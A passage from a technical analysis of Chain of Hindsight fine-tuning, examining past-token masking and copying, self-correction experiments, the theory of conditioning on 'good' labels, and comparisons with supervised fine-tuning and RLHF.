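A fixed rate of 15% gave no improvement without examples and made the model worse with one example. Rates drawn from a range did better overall, although the fixed 10% beat the range up to 10% in the first column. The averages obscure large swings on single tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that is one of the eight tasks, the score without examples rose from 45.9 to 56, which accounts for more than a third of the best setting's average gain. The table therefore supports masking lightly and varying the rate, but it doesn't establish precisely how lightly to mask.

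### Scores at three masking rates

For CoH, the early preprints compare three rates, in the same table of component changes that the conference version leaves out.

| Masking rate | ROUGE average | Dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.15 (default) | 26.90 | 78.8% |
| 0.3 | 25.40 | 70.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the first row that masking is crucial for preventing the model from "simply copying similar tokens". A drop of 1.55 ROUGE points and 3.6 points of accuracy is weak support for that conclusion. If the dialogue test again had 1,000 pairs, the choice of pairs alone would give the difference between two accuracies a standard error of up to 1.9 points. The 3.6-point drop could therefore be just under two standard errors, before counting any variation between training runs. The model with no masking also still scored higher than plain SFT, which got 24.87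 ROUGE and 62.3% accuracy in the same table, and that would be hard to explain if copying ruined training on joined answers.

The third row doesn't fit the copying explanation well. A masking rate of 0.3 interferes with copying much more than 0.15 does, so if copying were the main problem, the higher rate should have helped more, or at least done better than no masking. Instead, ROUGE was the same as without masking, and dialogue accuracy fell by a further 4.7 points.

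The explanation could still hold if heavy masking also does harm of its own, which it surely does. It removes nearly a third of the Reddit post that the model has to summarise. It may also remove the word "good" or "bad" from the feedback phrase, in which case the model is in effect training on a mixture of good and bad answers and learns nothing about the difference. The drop is largest on the dialogue test, where a missing label would plausibly hurt most because the model has to tell a preferred conversation from a rejected one. Exempting the feedback phrases from masking would be an easy way to test this.

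The result in the first row may also reflect a lack of dropout, the standard technique of switching off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise its data. Liu and colleagues left dropout out because they were using past-token masking, and cited the FCM paper for the choice. But that paper omitted dropout only from pretraining and used a rate of 0.1 for fine-tuning, and CoH is a fine-tuning method. If the run without masking also had no dropout, it had neither safeguard against memorising, and its lower scores could come from ordinary overfitting. Overfitting was evidently a danger here, given how far the scores fell when Liu and colleagues removed the pretraining loss. A run with dropout and no masking would separate the effect of overfitting from that of copying.

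The recommended masking rate also changed between versions. The first preprint gives 15%, a later one gives a range from 0 to 15%, and the final version gives a range from 0 to 5%. If the software draws evenly from each range, the average share of hidden tokens fell from 15% to 7.5% and then to 2.5%. The final version still presents masking as the solution to copying but does not compare rates, so the only published evidence for masking in CoH is for a higher rate than the final version recommends.

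### How much copying the mask can stop

A simplified calculation gives a sense of scale. To copy B after the second A, an induction head uses the earlier A and the earlier B, as described above. If the software hides each token independently with probability $\eta$, both are visible with probability

$$(1 - \eta)^2$$

The formula doesn't include the second A because that is the token at the model's current position. A standard transformer carries that token forward directly, so blocking attention doesn't remove it.

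If the rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\eta$, this probability averages $\big(1 - (1-\eta)^3\big)/(3\eta)$. The table gives both versions, along with the loss on the second answer from the earlier example, assuming a shared token adds 0.1 nats to the loss when the model can copy it and 2.5 nats when it can't.

| $\eta$ | Can copy, fixed rate | Can copy, rate between 0 and $\eta$ | Loss on second answer, fixed rate |
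|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 17 nats |
| 0.05 | 90% | 95% | 28 nats |
| 0.15 | 72% | 86% | 47 nats |
| 0.3 | 49% | 73% | 72 nats |

None of the masking settings makes copying a bad strategy. At the rate in the final paper, a model could copy about 95% of the shared tokens as if there were no mask. Even with a fixed rate of 0.3, copying would save it 53 of the 125 nats.

The actual chance of copying is probably even higher, because matching a single previous token is only the simplest form of the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that larger models use a more complex process that still retrieves tokens by matching repeated subsequences. A model that matches on several words can find the right spot even when one of them is masked. If the mask hides "mostly" in the first tides answer, the words "The tides come" are still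 enough for the model to continue with "from the". It may also be able to guess the missing word from grammar alone.

So past-token masking at these rates can't work by preventing copying, but it could still make copying less harmful. At a fixed rate of 0.05, the mask blocks copying for only four or five of the 45 shared tokens, but these now add 2.5 nats each to the loss, 11 in total. Counting the five differing tokens, the part of the loss that the model can't reduce by copying rises from 12.5 nats to 23.5, out of a total of 28. At a fixed rate of 0.15, it rises to 44 nats. Under light masking, the model copies most of the shared words and gets some practice at producing the rest, although filling in a missing word with the rest of the earlier answer in view is much easier than writing an answer from scratch.

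A second experiment from the 2022 paper fits this reading. Liu, Geng and colleagues also tried a version in which each training text appears twice in a row, which is about as strong an invitation to copy as one could design. They hid random tokens in the text, so that when the model reached such a token in the second pass it could not look it up in the first. It could, however, see the words that came after it there, which ordinary next-token prediction never allows. Most of the second pass was still open to plain copying. The models came out well anyway, with fine-tuned SuperGLUE scores of 73.5 and 87.8, compared with 67.0 and 80.7 for ordinary training, and about the same scores without fine-tuning as the single-pass version. Evidently a sequence can be mostly copyable and still teach a model something, perhaps because the hidden tokens do the teaching. (There was no run that repeated the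 text without masking, so how much the mask contributed is unknown. The first pass also gave the model normal practice, much as single answers do in CoH.)

The other possible explanation is that masking is a good regularizer. In the pretraining comparison, ordinary dropout lowered the smaller model's average from 55.7 to 55.4, while a fixed masking rate of 10% raised it to 58.2. Using both gave 57.7. The pretraining texts weren't pairs of similar answers, so the gain from masking had little to do with the copying problem that Liu and colleagues later used it to solve.

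### Copying in self-correction training

The worry about copying is reasonable even if the remedy is weak. The best evidence comes from attempts to train models to correct their own answers, where the training text closely resembles a bad-first CoH sequence. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The model answers a problem, is instructed to fix any error in its answer, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right.

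One training set paired wrong answers with correct answers to the same problems, and the model was fine-tuned to produce the correct answer given the wrong one. Another consisted of the model's own successful revisions. A later experiment added examples in which both answers were correct, to teach the model when to leave a good answer alone. The table gives the share of problems the model solved on each attempt.

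| Training data | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

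Revising its answers lowers the base model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training on wrong–right pairs, revision raises accuracy by 1.8 points, mostly because the model changes fewer right answers to wrong ones. It corrects wrong answers on 5.4% of problems, up only slightly from 4.6%. With right–right pairs added to the training data, the second attempt never changes whether the answer is correct.

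Kumar and colleagues also measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the first answer into the second, relative to their length. The base model sometimes rewrote its answer heavily, while the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Their training rewarded a better second answer, but they learned to copy the first.

The parallel with CoH isn't perfect. CoH labels the earlier answer, and a "Bad:" label signals that something should change. The models in the mathematics experiments had to detect any error themselves, and returning the same answer is sensible for a model that can't. Copying was also visible in those experiments because the test asked for a second attempt, whereas a model trained with CoH normally answers only once.

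In one test, Liu and colleagues had the CoH and RLHF models summarise a post, then asked for a better and more accurate summary, and then for another. They report that the CoH model's ROUGE scores rose over the second and third attempts, while the RLHF model's did not. A model that merely copied its previous summary would have scored the same each time, so the CoH model must have done more than copy. But it was trained with masking, and there is no matching run without it. It would be more informative to train models at several masking rates and compare the edit distance between their successive summaries, a measure Kumar and colleagues used.

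The mathematics experiments also revealed a problem that masking would not fix. During training on fixed pairs, the model got steadily better at correcting the original model's first answers, including those to problems it had not seen, but it got worse at correcting its own answers, whose mistakes no longer matched those in the data. CoH also trains on a fixed collection of answers, mostly from other models, so a CoH model used to revise its own answers will probably have the same problem to some degree.

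Kumar and colleagues' solution was to train the model on its own attempts with reinforcement learning. The first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the base model's, so that the model can't learn to give a good first answer and then copy it. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for improving between them. They report that self-correction on the mathematics problems improved by 15.6 points over the base model. Since the base model lost 11.2 points by revising, the net gain from a second attempt would be a little over four points, which is modest for such a complex method.

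### Other remedies

A developer who wants to keep the simple training loop has several options that act on copying more directly than a light random mask.

One way to reduce copying is to choose less similar pairs. If the two answers share 20 of 50 tokens instead of 45, the total loss on the second is 77 nats under the same assumptions, and the model has to write most of it. But dissimilar answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, so the comparison is harder to learn from than a clear contrast such as "Earth's" against "Moon's". Dissimilar pairs may also be scarce, because the answers in a collection often come from the same model.

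Varying the length of the chains works differently, because a sequence with one answer has no other answer to copy. This may partly explain why scores fell when Liu and colleagues fixed the length. Single answers give the model other material to learn from, but they don't make the comparisons more useful.

The third option is to change the weights in the loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* uses a training method called HAPAX, which leaves out of the loss every token that a model could predict by repeating what followed an earlier match, but keeps those tokens visible as context. In the example with 45 shared tokens, if the five changes are scattered through the answer, this rule would drop about 40 of the shared tokens from the loss and keep the five changes and the words just after each one. A milder version would keep all the tokens in the loss and give more weight to the ones that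 differ. Either version would focus training on the part of the second answer that might carry information about quality, whereas random masking hides tokens regardless of whether they are worth copying.

HAPAX was designed for pretraining, so its effect on preference data is an open question. Weighting by difference would teach the model arbitrary choices more strongly, because the words that differ are often synonyms. It also stops rewarding copying but does nothing to reduce it.

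A developer wouldn't want to remove the ability to copy altogether, because people ask models to fix one sentence and leave the rest alone, and a model that couldn't repeat its context would be useless for that. *Copy-Paste Language Models* instead gives the model a dedicated copying component. The resulting models copy better than ordinary ones, and the rest of the network contains fewer induction heads (4 instead of 13 to 15 in the test with random sequences). This design might allow a cleaner experiment than any masking rate. One could fine-tune on CoH sequences with the copying component switched off, switch it on again for use, and see whether the model had learned more from the pairs of answers.

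## What asking for a "good" answer does to the output distribution

Suppose a model has seen unlimited labelled answers and learned the exact distribution of answers that follow "Good:". Bayes' rule then determines what it writes when a user asks for a good answer. The improvement is smaller than one might expect, because if the labels come from preference pairs, no answer can become more than twice as likely as it was in the data. Plain SFT on the preferred answers has the same target distribution.

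### Conditioning as reweighting

The simplest case is conditional SFT, where each training sequence has a single labelled answer. Assume for now that the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the training answers, and let $P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ be the chance that a judge marks answer $y$ as good. A perfectly trained model asked for "good" then follows

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

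The denominator is the share of all answers to the prompt that get the label "good". An answer becomes more likely if it gets the label more often than this average, and less likely if it gets the label less often. Its probability falls to zero if the judge always rejects it, and stays at zero if the reference model never writes it, even if it would be a good answer.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, derive this formula for a feedback-conditional policy (FCP), a model trained to produce the answer that would receive a given piece of written feedback. They point out that nobody can sample from the formula directly, because the judge only rates complete answers and the model has to choose one token at a time. The trained model has to approximate a token-level version of the same rule:

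$$\pi(y_t \mid x, \text{good}, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(\text{good} \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The fraction compares the chance of a good final answer after the new token with the chance before it. To follow the label properly, the model therefore has to estimate how a half-written answer will turn out. PPO trains a separate value function for a similar purpose, but in conditional training the model has to learn the estimate implicitly from next-token prediction.

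### The same result as a reward problem

Luo and colleagues also show that this distribution solves a problem of the kind RLHF poses. Take the logarithm of the chance of a "good" label as the reward, and subtract the KL divergence from the reference model. For any candidate distribution $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log P(\text{good} \mid x, y)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log P(\text{good} \mid x) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, \text{good})\big)$$

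The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The left side is therefore largest when $\pi$ is the distribution for "good". In RLHF terms, conditioning on "good" maximizes the reward $\log P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ with a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 1.

This reward can't rise above zero. An answer that the judge marks good 75% of the time scores −0.29, only 0.29 below a perfect answer, while one marked good 1% of the time scores −4.6. Conditioning is therefore much better at getting rid of bad answers than at promoting excellent ones. The developer also can't strengthen the effect by lowering $\beta$, which is possible in RLHF.

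When the label records a fact, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, $P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ is either 0 or 1. Conditioning on "good" then keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, so the ideal model is always right as long as the reference model is sometimes right.

Reinforcement learning on this objective and next-token training reach the same solution only if the model can match the target exactly. Reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence from the model to the target, averaged over the model's own answers, while next-token training minimises the divergence from the target to the model, averaged over the answers in the data. If the model can't match the target, next-token training tends to make it spread its probability widely, because the loss is large when the model gives very low probability to an answer in the data. Reinforcement learning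 may make it concentrate its probability on a few safe answers. Luo and colleagues chose next-token training because a developer can collect feedback from people but can't usually compute the probability that they would have given it.

### Preference pairs at most double a probability

Each preference pair has one answer marked as better and one marked as worse. Half of all answers are therefore "good", and the formula becomes

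$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = 2\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y) \;\le\; 2\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference model writes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each pair consists of two answers sampled independently from the reference model. The judge always prefers C to B and B to A, and picks either answer with equal probability when the two are identical.

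A can be labeled "good" only if it is paired with another A and wins the coin flip, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. B beats A and wins half its pairings with another B, so its probability is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. For C, the probability is 0.95. Multiplying each by twice the answer's original probability gives 0.36 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.19 for C. C, the best answer, is almost twice as common as before, but A, the worst, is still more common than C.

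A developer could get the same distribution without any training by drawing two answers from the reference model and keeping the better one. This is the smallest case of *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution. If $F(y)$ is the chance that a reference answer is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it is strictly worse, then

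$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

With $n = 2$, B gets $0.9^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.45$, as before. Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-$n$ answers beat reference answers at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. For pairs, the limit is two-thirds, and the win rate in the example is 63% if ties count as half a win. They also prove that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For pairs, this bound is 0.19 nats, and the divergence in the example is 0.12. So asking for a "good" answer keeps the model close to the reference model.

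RLHF can push much harder. Its objective also has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, their original probabilities are multiplied by 1, 7.4 and 54.6. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. The table compares this with several other procedures. The last column gives the chance of beating a new answer from the reference model, with ties counted as half.

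| Procedure | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Asked for "bad" | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 37% |
| Asked for "good" | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 63% |
| Asked for "good", judge right 84% of the time | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 59% |
| Second round with new pairs | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Third round with new pairs | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 86% |
| RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 85% |

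The row with the imperfect judge is probably closer to real data. Two judges who each pick the better answer 84% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 73% of pairs, which is about how often Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed. Errors in the labels move the result closer to the reference model.

The RLHF row also has drawbacks. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 1.06 nats, nearly nine times that of the "good" row, and it depends on the rewards being right. When a reward model overrates an answer, RLHF with a small $\beta$ can make that answer many times more likely, whereas conditioning on labels from pairs can at most double its probability.

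In rounds that use new pairs, the developer samples from the improved model, collects new labels and trains again. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of loop, in which a person picks one of $K$ samples from the current model and the next model trains only on the picks. Each round multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor below $K$, so a small $K$ limits how much the model can change in one round.

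Ferbach and colleagues assume that people choose by the same noisy rule that reward models use to turn a gap in scores into a probability. As $K$ grows, one round approaches the RLHF solution with $\beta = 1$, and $t$ rounds approach the solution with $\beta = 1/t$. Two rounds of picking from enormous batches would therefore also give the RLHF row in the table. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that with enough rounds the model keeps only the answers with the highest reward it could reach at the start.

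The weak effect comes from using pairs once, not from supervised training itself. In general, asking for a "good" answer can multiply an answer's probability by at most $1/P(\text{good} \mid x)$. If labelers gave the label only to the best of ten answers, that answer's probability could rise up to tenfold, but only a tenth of the answers would carry the label.

### SFT on the preferred answers has the same target

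SFT on preferred answers trains the model to match the distribution of answers that judges preferred, $\pi(y \mid x, \text{good})$. Conditional SFT trains on the same answers after the word "good" and on the rejected answers after the word "bad". With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the rejected answers affect only what the model writes when asked for "bad", so asking for "good" gives the same distribution of answers as SFT on preferred answers.

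As Liu and colleagues argue, CoH's training data contains more information than SFT's because it includes both good and bad answers. But the extra information doesn't change the ideal output, so any advantage must come from how the model generalises from limited data, or from having a second answer in its context.

Generalisation could well matter. Half of the reference distribution consists of good answers and half of bad ones, so

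$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \pi(y \mid x, \text{bad})$$

A model could in principle use its starting distribution and what it learns from bad answers to work out the good ones by subtraction. In the example, this gives A a probability of 2 × 0.6 − 0.84 = 0.36 among good answers. But the loss doesn't require the model to do this calculation. It may equally learn from the bad answers only what a Reddit summary looks like, and not which summaries people prefer.

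The theory of return-conditioned learning covers a close parallel. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) compares training on all recorded episodes, each labelled with its total reward, with imitating only the best fraction of them. Imitation discards the remaining episodes, which the conditional model might learn from. But the conditional model must also learn how behaviour varies with the label, which may require a larger model.

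With preference pairs, SFT discards half the answers, so conditional training can at most double the sample size. In the error bounds that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove, the term that depends on sample size is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, so doubling the data cuts it by about 16%. These bounds are upper limits and may be far above the actual error, but they give no reason to expect a large gain from the rejected half.

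Luo and colleagues are more optimistic about generalisation when the feedback is written. Purely positive comments may be rare in the data, but a model that understands language could combine what it learned from "correct but verbose" and "concise but wrong" to produce a correct and concise answer. They compare this to an image generator that has seen bananas on tables and men on surfboards, and can draw a banana surfing. Such a model could plausibly do better than the formula, since it would write answers that hardly appear in its data. Labels of only "good" and "bad" give it much less information to combine. Even with written feedback, their model did slightly worse than one fine-tuned on correct answers alone until they also trained it on newly sampled answers.

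Unlike an SFT model, a conditional model also has a distribution for bad answers. The ratio $\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) / \pi(y \mid x, \text{bad})$ equals the odds that a judge marks the answer as good, so it works as a built-in reward model. In the example, the ratio is 0.43 for A, 3 for B and 19 for C. Multiplying the "good" probabilities by this ratio and rescaling would give 0.03, 0.26 and 0.71, an even stronger shift toward good answers than in the RLHF result. A developer could use the ratio to rank several sampled answers. But CoH only appends a positive phrase and generates an answer, so its answers don't benefit from the ratio.

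### Where real datasets break the assumptions

In the 2023 experiments, most of the answers came from models other than GPT-J, the model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, so the distribution of the data replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in every formula. The limit of two still holds, but relative to the distribution of the data. Relative to GPT-J, an answer's probability could change by any factor, because the data consist almost entirely of chatbot replies, which GPT-J may almost never write. The KL term also measures distance from the data, so training on the labelled sequences does not keep the model close to its starting point.

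The answers in a pair may also not be independent. Suppose a strong model and a weak model each supply one answer to every pair, and the strong model always wins. Asking for "good" then gives the strong model's distribution, which beats a random answer from the collection 75% of the time, above the two-thirds limit for independent pairs. Asking for "good" still can't more than double any answer's probability, because that limit only requires that half of the answers get the label.

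The assumption of unlimited data is the least realistic. The TL;DR dataset has about three comparisons per post, far too few to learn the distribution of preferred summaries for that post, so the model has to learn what people like from thousands of other posts. The formulas therefore describe the target of each training objective, but developers need experiments to measure how close a model gets to it. Two methods with the same target can still produce considerably different results after training on a small dataset.

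### A bad answer in training and none in use

The remaining possible advantage of CoH is the second answer in view. In a bad-first sequence, the model predicts a better answer $y$ after seeing a worse one $z$. With independent pairs, the ideal prediction is

$$\pi(y \mid x, z\ \text{bad}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(y\ \text{beats}\ z)$$

If the worse answer is A, the better one is A, B or C with probabilities 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14 (it can be another A because of the coin flip). If the worse answer is B, the better one is B or C with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the worse answer is C, the better one must also be C. So the model can make a sharper prediction when it is given the worse answer.

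In normal use, the prompt contains no worse answer to improve on. The worse answers in the data are A 84% of the time, B 15% and C 1%. Averaging the three predictions with these weights gives 0.36 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.19 for C, which is exactly the distribution for conditional SFT. The comparison helps the model predict its training data, but in the ideal case it adds nothing when the prompt has no earlier answer.

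A real CoH model could still benefit through generalisation, if comparing answers during training teaches it features of good writing that it also uses when it writes from the prompt alone.

A user can make the prompt match the training format by leaving an earlier answer in it and asking for a better one. Liu and colleagues did this in the summary experiment mentioned earlier, where repeated requests for a better summary raised the CoH model's ROUGE scores but not the RLHF model's.

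The worked example shows how much an ideal model could gain this way. Suppose the model samples its first answer from the "good" distribution, and the user then labels each answer "bad" and asks again.

| Attempt | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 63% |
| Second, first answer in view | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 76% |
| Third, second answer in view | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 84% |

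The second attempt does about as well as a second round of training with new pairs (0.13, 0.53, 0.34), but without new samples, labels or retraining. The third attempt's distribution is close to the RLHF result. If a real CoH model behaved anything like this, that would be a strong argument for putting two answers in one sequence, because the second and third answers go beyond plain SFT's target.

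The published experiment is only weak evidence that training on joined sequences teaches a model to improve its answers on request. It measured ROUGE, a poor guide to what people prefer. In the prompts, each earlier summary followed the words "A helpful answer:", whereas in the training sequences, the answer that came before a better one had a negative label. So either the model relied on its general understanding of the word "better", or the scores rose for some other reason. The experiment also didn't include conditional SFT in the comparison. Giving the same requests to a conditional model would show whether the joined sequences taught the improvement or whether any model trained on such phrases could do it.

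Standard RLHF trains a model to give its best answer straight away, and a model that has done so has little room to improve when asked again. This could explain the RLHF model's flat scores, from which Liu and colleagues conclude that it cannot understand what the user wants. In the example, the RLHF model's first answer is slightly better than the ideal CoH model's third.

### Asking for results that are rare in the data

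The theory of conditioning on a desired outcome is best developed in reinforcement learning, where the label is the return, the total reward of an episode. Brandfonbrener and colleagues start from the same formula, with actions in place of answers. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses it and describes the result as the recorded behaviour with greater weight on actions that led to the requested return.

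Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that asking for a high return works under fairly strict conditions. The requested return must occur in the data with a probability of at least $\alpha$. Each action must have its usual effect, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. And the request must go down as the agent collects rewards, so that it always states how much is still to come. An ideally trained model then falls short of the requested return by at most

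$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If nothing is left to chance ($\epsilon = 0$) and the user requests the best achievable return, the model behaves optimally.

Adding a token to a text has no random effect, so writing text seems to suit these conditions. But the label from a preference pair depends on which other answer was in the pair. In the example, answer A gets an undeserved "good" label 30% of the time. If a whole answer is treated as one action, $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. This gives a bound of 1.2, which guarantees nothing because the reward can't exceed 1.

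In an example from the same paper, one action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while another succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. The second action's lucky successes are therefore as common in the data as the first action's successes, at 9% each. A model asked for success chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although always taking the better action would succeed 90% of the time. The same problem can arise with preference data when a good answer is unusual and a common mediocre one is often labeled "good" by luck.

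Asking for the highest possible result can be worse still. In another case, a safe action always earns 0.9, while a gamble has a 10% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. Only the gamble can earn 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. By analogy, a developer who labelled only top-rated answers "perfect" would favour answers that split opinion over ones that everyone finds very good.

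Rare labels also make learning harder. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a second bound, on the loss from imperfect training, which is also proportional to $1/\alpha$. If the share of answers with the label falls from half to one in a hundred, this bound becomes 50 times larger, other things being equal. They also construct a task without any randomness in which the model learns to choose the right first action only from returns that occur in fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, this means fewer than one in ten billion episodes. Requesting a more common positive return makes the model more likely to choose the wrong action.

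They saw the same problem in a simulation where a point moves around a plane and earns a reward for reaching a goal in the centre. The recorded data came from a random walk that tended to drift towards one corner. The conditional models did well when the reward rose gradually near the goal. But when a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, hardly any recorded walk ended with a positive return, and models asked for a high return never learned to achieve even a positive one. On most of the standard datasets they tried, methods that estimate the value of individual steps did better than conditioning, since they can combine good parts of different episodes. Conditioning did well where the recorded behaviour was already good. *RvS* (Emmons et al., 2022) likewise found conditional methods comparatively weak on random data.

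CoH avoids the worst of this because half of its training answers carry the label it asks for, but this also limits it to the small effect calculated above. Asking for "a flawless expert answer" might increase the effect, but the theory doesn't guarantee this for a label that never appeared in training. The model can only guess from its general knowledge of language what such an answer would look like.

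## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning and its variants

In the ideal case, a model trained with CoH and asked for a good answer writes only what SFT on the preferred answers would also produce. The argument for CoH over simpler supervised methods therefore depends on experiments. Liu and colleagues compared CoH with four such methods, and it scored higher than all of them. The comparison with conditional SFT matters most, because that method uses the same answers and labels but never shows the model two answers at once.

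### What each method does with a rejected answer

Plain SFT leaves out the rejected answers, while SFT on all data trains the model to imitate preferred and rejected answers in the same way. Unlikelihood training teaches the model to imitate the preferred answers and lowers the probability of the rejected ones. Conditional SFT trains the model to imitate both kinds, but with a label in front of each.

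The earlier three-answer example, in which judges prefer C to B and B to A, shows each method's objective. Win rates are again relative to the reference model.

| Method | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 63% |
| SFT on all data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 71% |
| Conditional SFT, asked for "good" | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 63% |

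SFT on all data reproduces the collection as it stands, so it learns nothing about preferences. Unlikelihood training looks best, but the table flatters it by treating each answer as a single token and giving both parts of the loss equal weight. Real answers have many tokens, and the usual form of the objective works on each of them separately:

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) + \alpha \sum_t \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\big)$$

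The earlier pair of answers about the tides differ only in "Moon's" and "Earth's", and their first six words are the same. For each of these six words, the objective adds $\log p$ from the preferred answer and $\alpha \log(1-p)$ from the rejected one. With $\alpha = 1$, the sum is largest when $p$ is one half, so training pulls the probability of perfectly good words towards 50% just because a bad answer also used them, which seems likely to damage the model's grammar.

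The formula in Liu and colleagues' preprint is riskier than the usual one because it subtracts $\gamma \log p$ for the rejected answers instead of adding $\alpha \log(1 - p)$. The usual form pushes down hard on likely tokens and hardly at all on unlikely ones. The printed form does the reverse, and the push never dies away. In the three-answer example, A makes up 36% of the preferred answers and 84% of the rejected ones, so once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.43, the model can raise the objective without limit by making A ever rarer. If the code matched the formula, a poor result would be weak evidence about unlikelihood training as other people use it.

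### Automatic scores

The early preprints give these scores for GPT-J and the models fine-tuned from it.

| Method | ROUGE average | Dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20.23 | 43.8% |
| Unlikelihood training | 19.97 | 41.5% |
| SFT on all data | 20.35 | 49.8% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 24.87 | 62.3% |
| Conditional SFT | 25.51 | 64.8% |
| CoH | 26.90 | 78.8% |

Liu and colleagues trained the SFT variants with the same techniques and hyperparameters as CoH, including the extra loss on pretraining text. That loss added six ROUGE points to CoH's score, so using it for CoH alone would have skewed the comparison. A smaller concern remains, which is that hyperparameters that suit CoH, such as its learning rate, may not suit the SFT variants and could put them at a disadvantage.

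Adding labels alone improves results only slightly. Conditional SFT beats plain SFT by 0.64 ROUGE points and 2.5 points of dialogue accuracy, and if the dialogue test had 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy gap could be as high as 2.1 points. CoH beats conditional SFT by a further 1.39 ROUGE points and 14 points of accuracy. Taken at face value, these results suggest that most of the gain comes from putting two answers in one sequence.

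The number of phrase templates is one reason to doubt that the chain explains CoH's advantage over conditional SFT. CoH uses 20 templates by default. With 15, its ROUGE score was the same but its dialogue accuracy was five points lower. With five, it scored 25.79 on ROUGE and 64.5% on dialogue accuracy, almost exactly matching conditional SFT. Liu and colleagues describe conditional SFT as conditioning on feedback without the chain, which doesn't establish how many templates it used. If it used all 20, CoH's 14-point lead in dialogue accuracy comes from having the second answer in view. If it used only a few, varied wording could explain nearly the whole difference, and the experiment would be very weak evidence about chains.

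The other reason is the dialogue test, which the preprint describes as prompting the model to classify human preference. If the prompt contained both dialogues, CoH had an advantage, because it was the only method in the table whose training data put two dialogues into one context. Such training can raise a model's score on this test without improving its writing.

If the dialogue labels are about as noisy as the ones Ouyang and colleagues collected, even a perfect model would reach only about 84%. So 78.8% is high for a six-billion-parameter model that was not trained to output a score.

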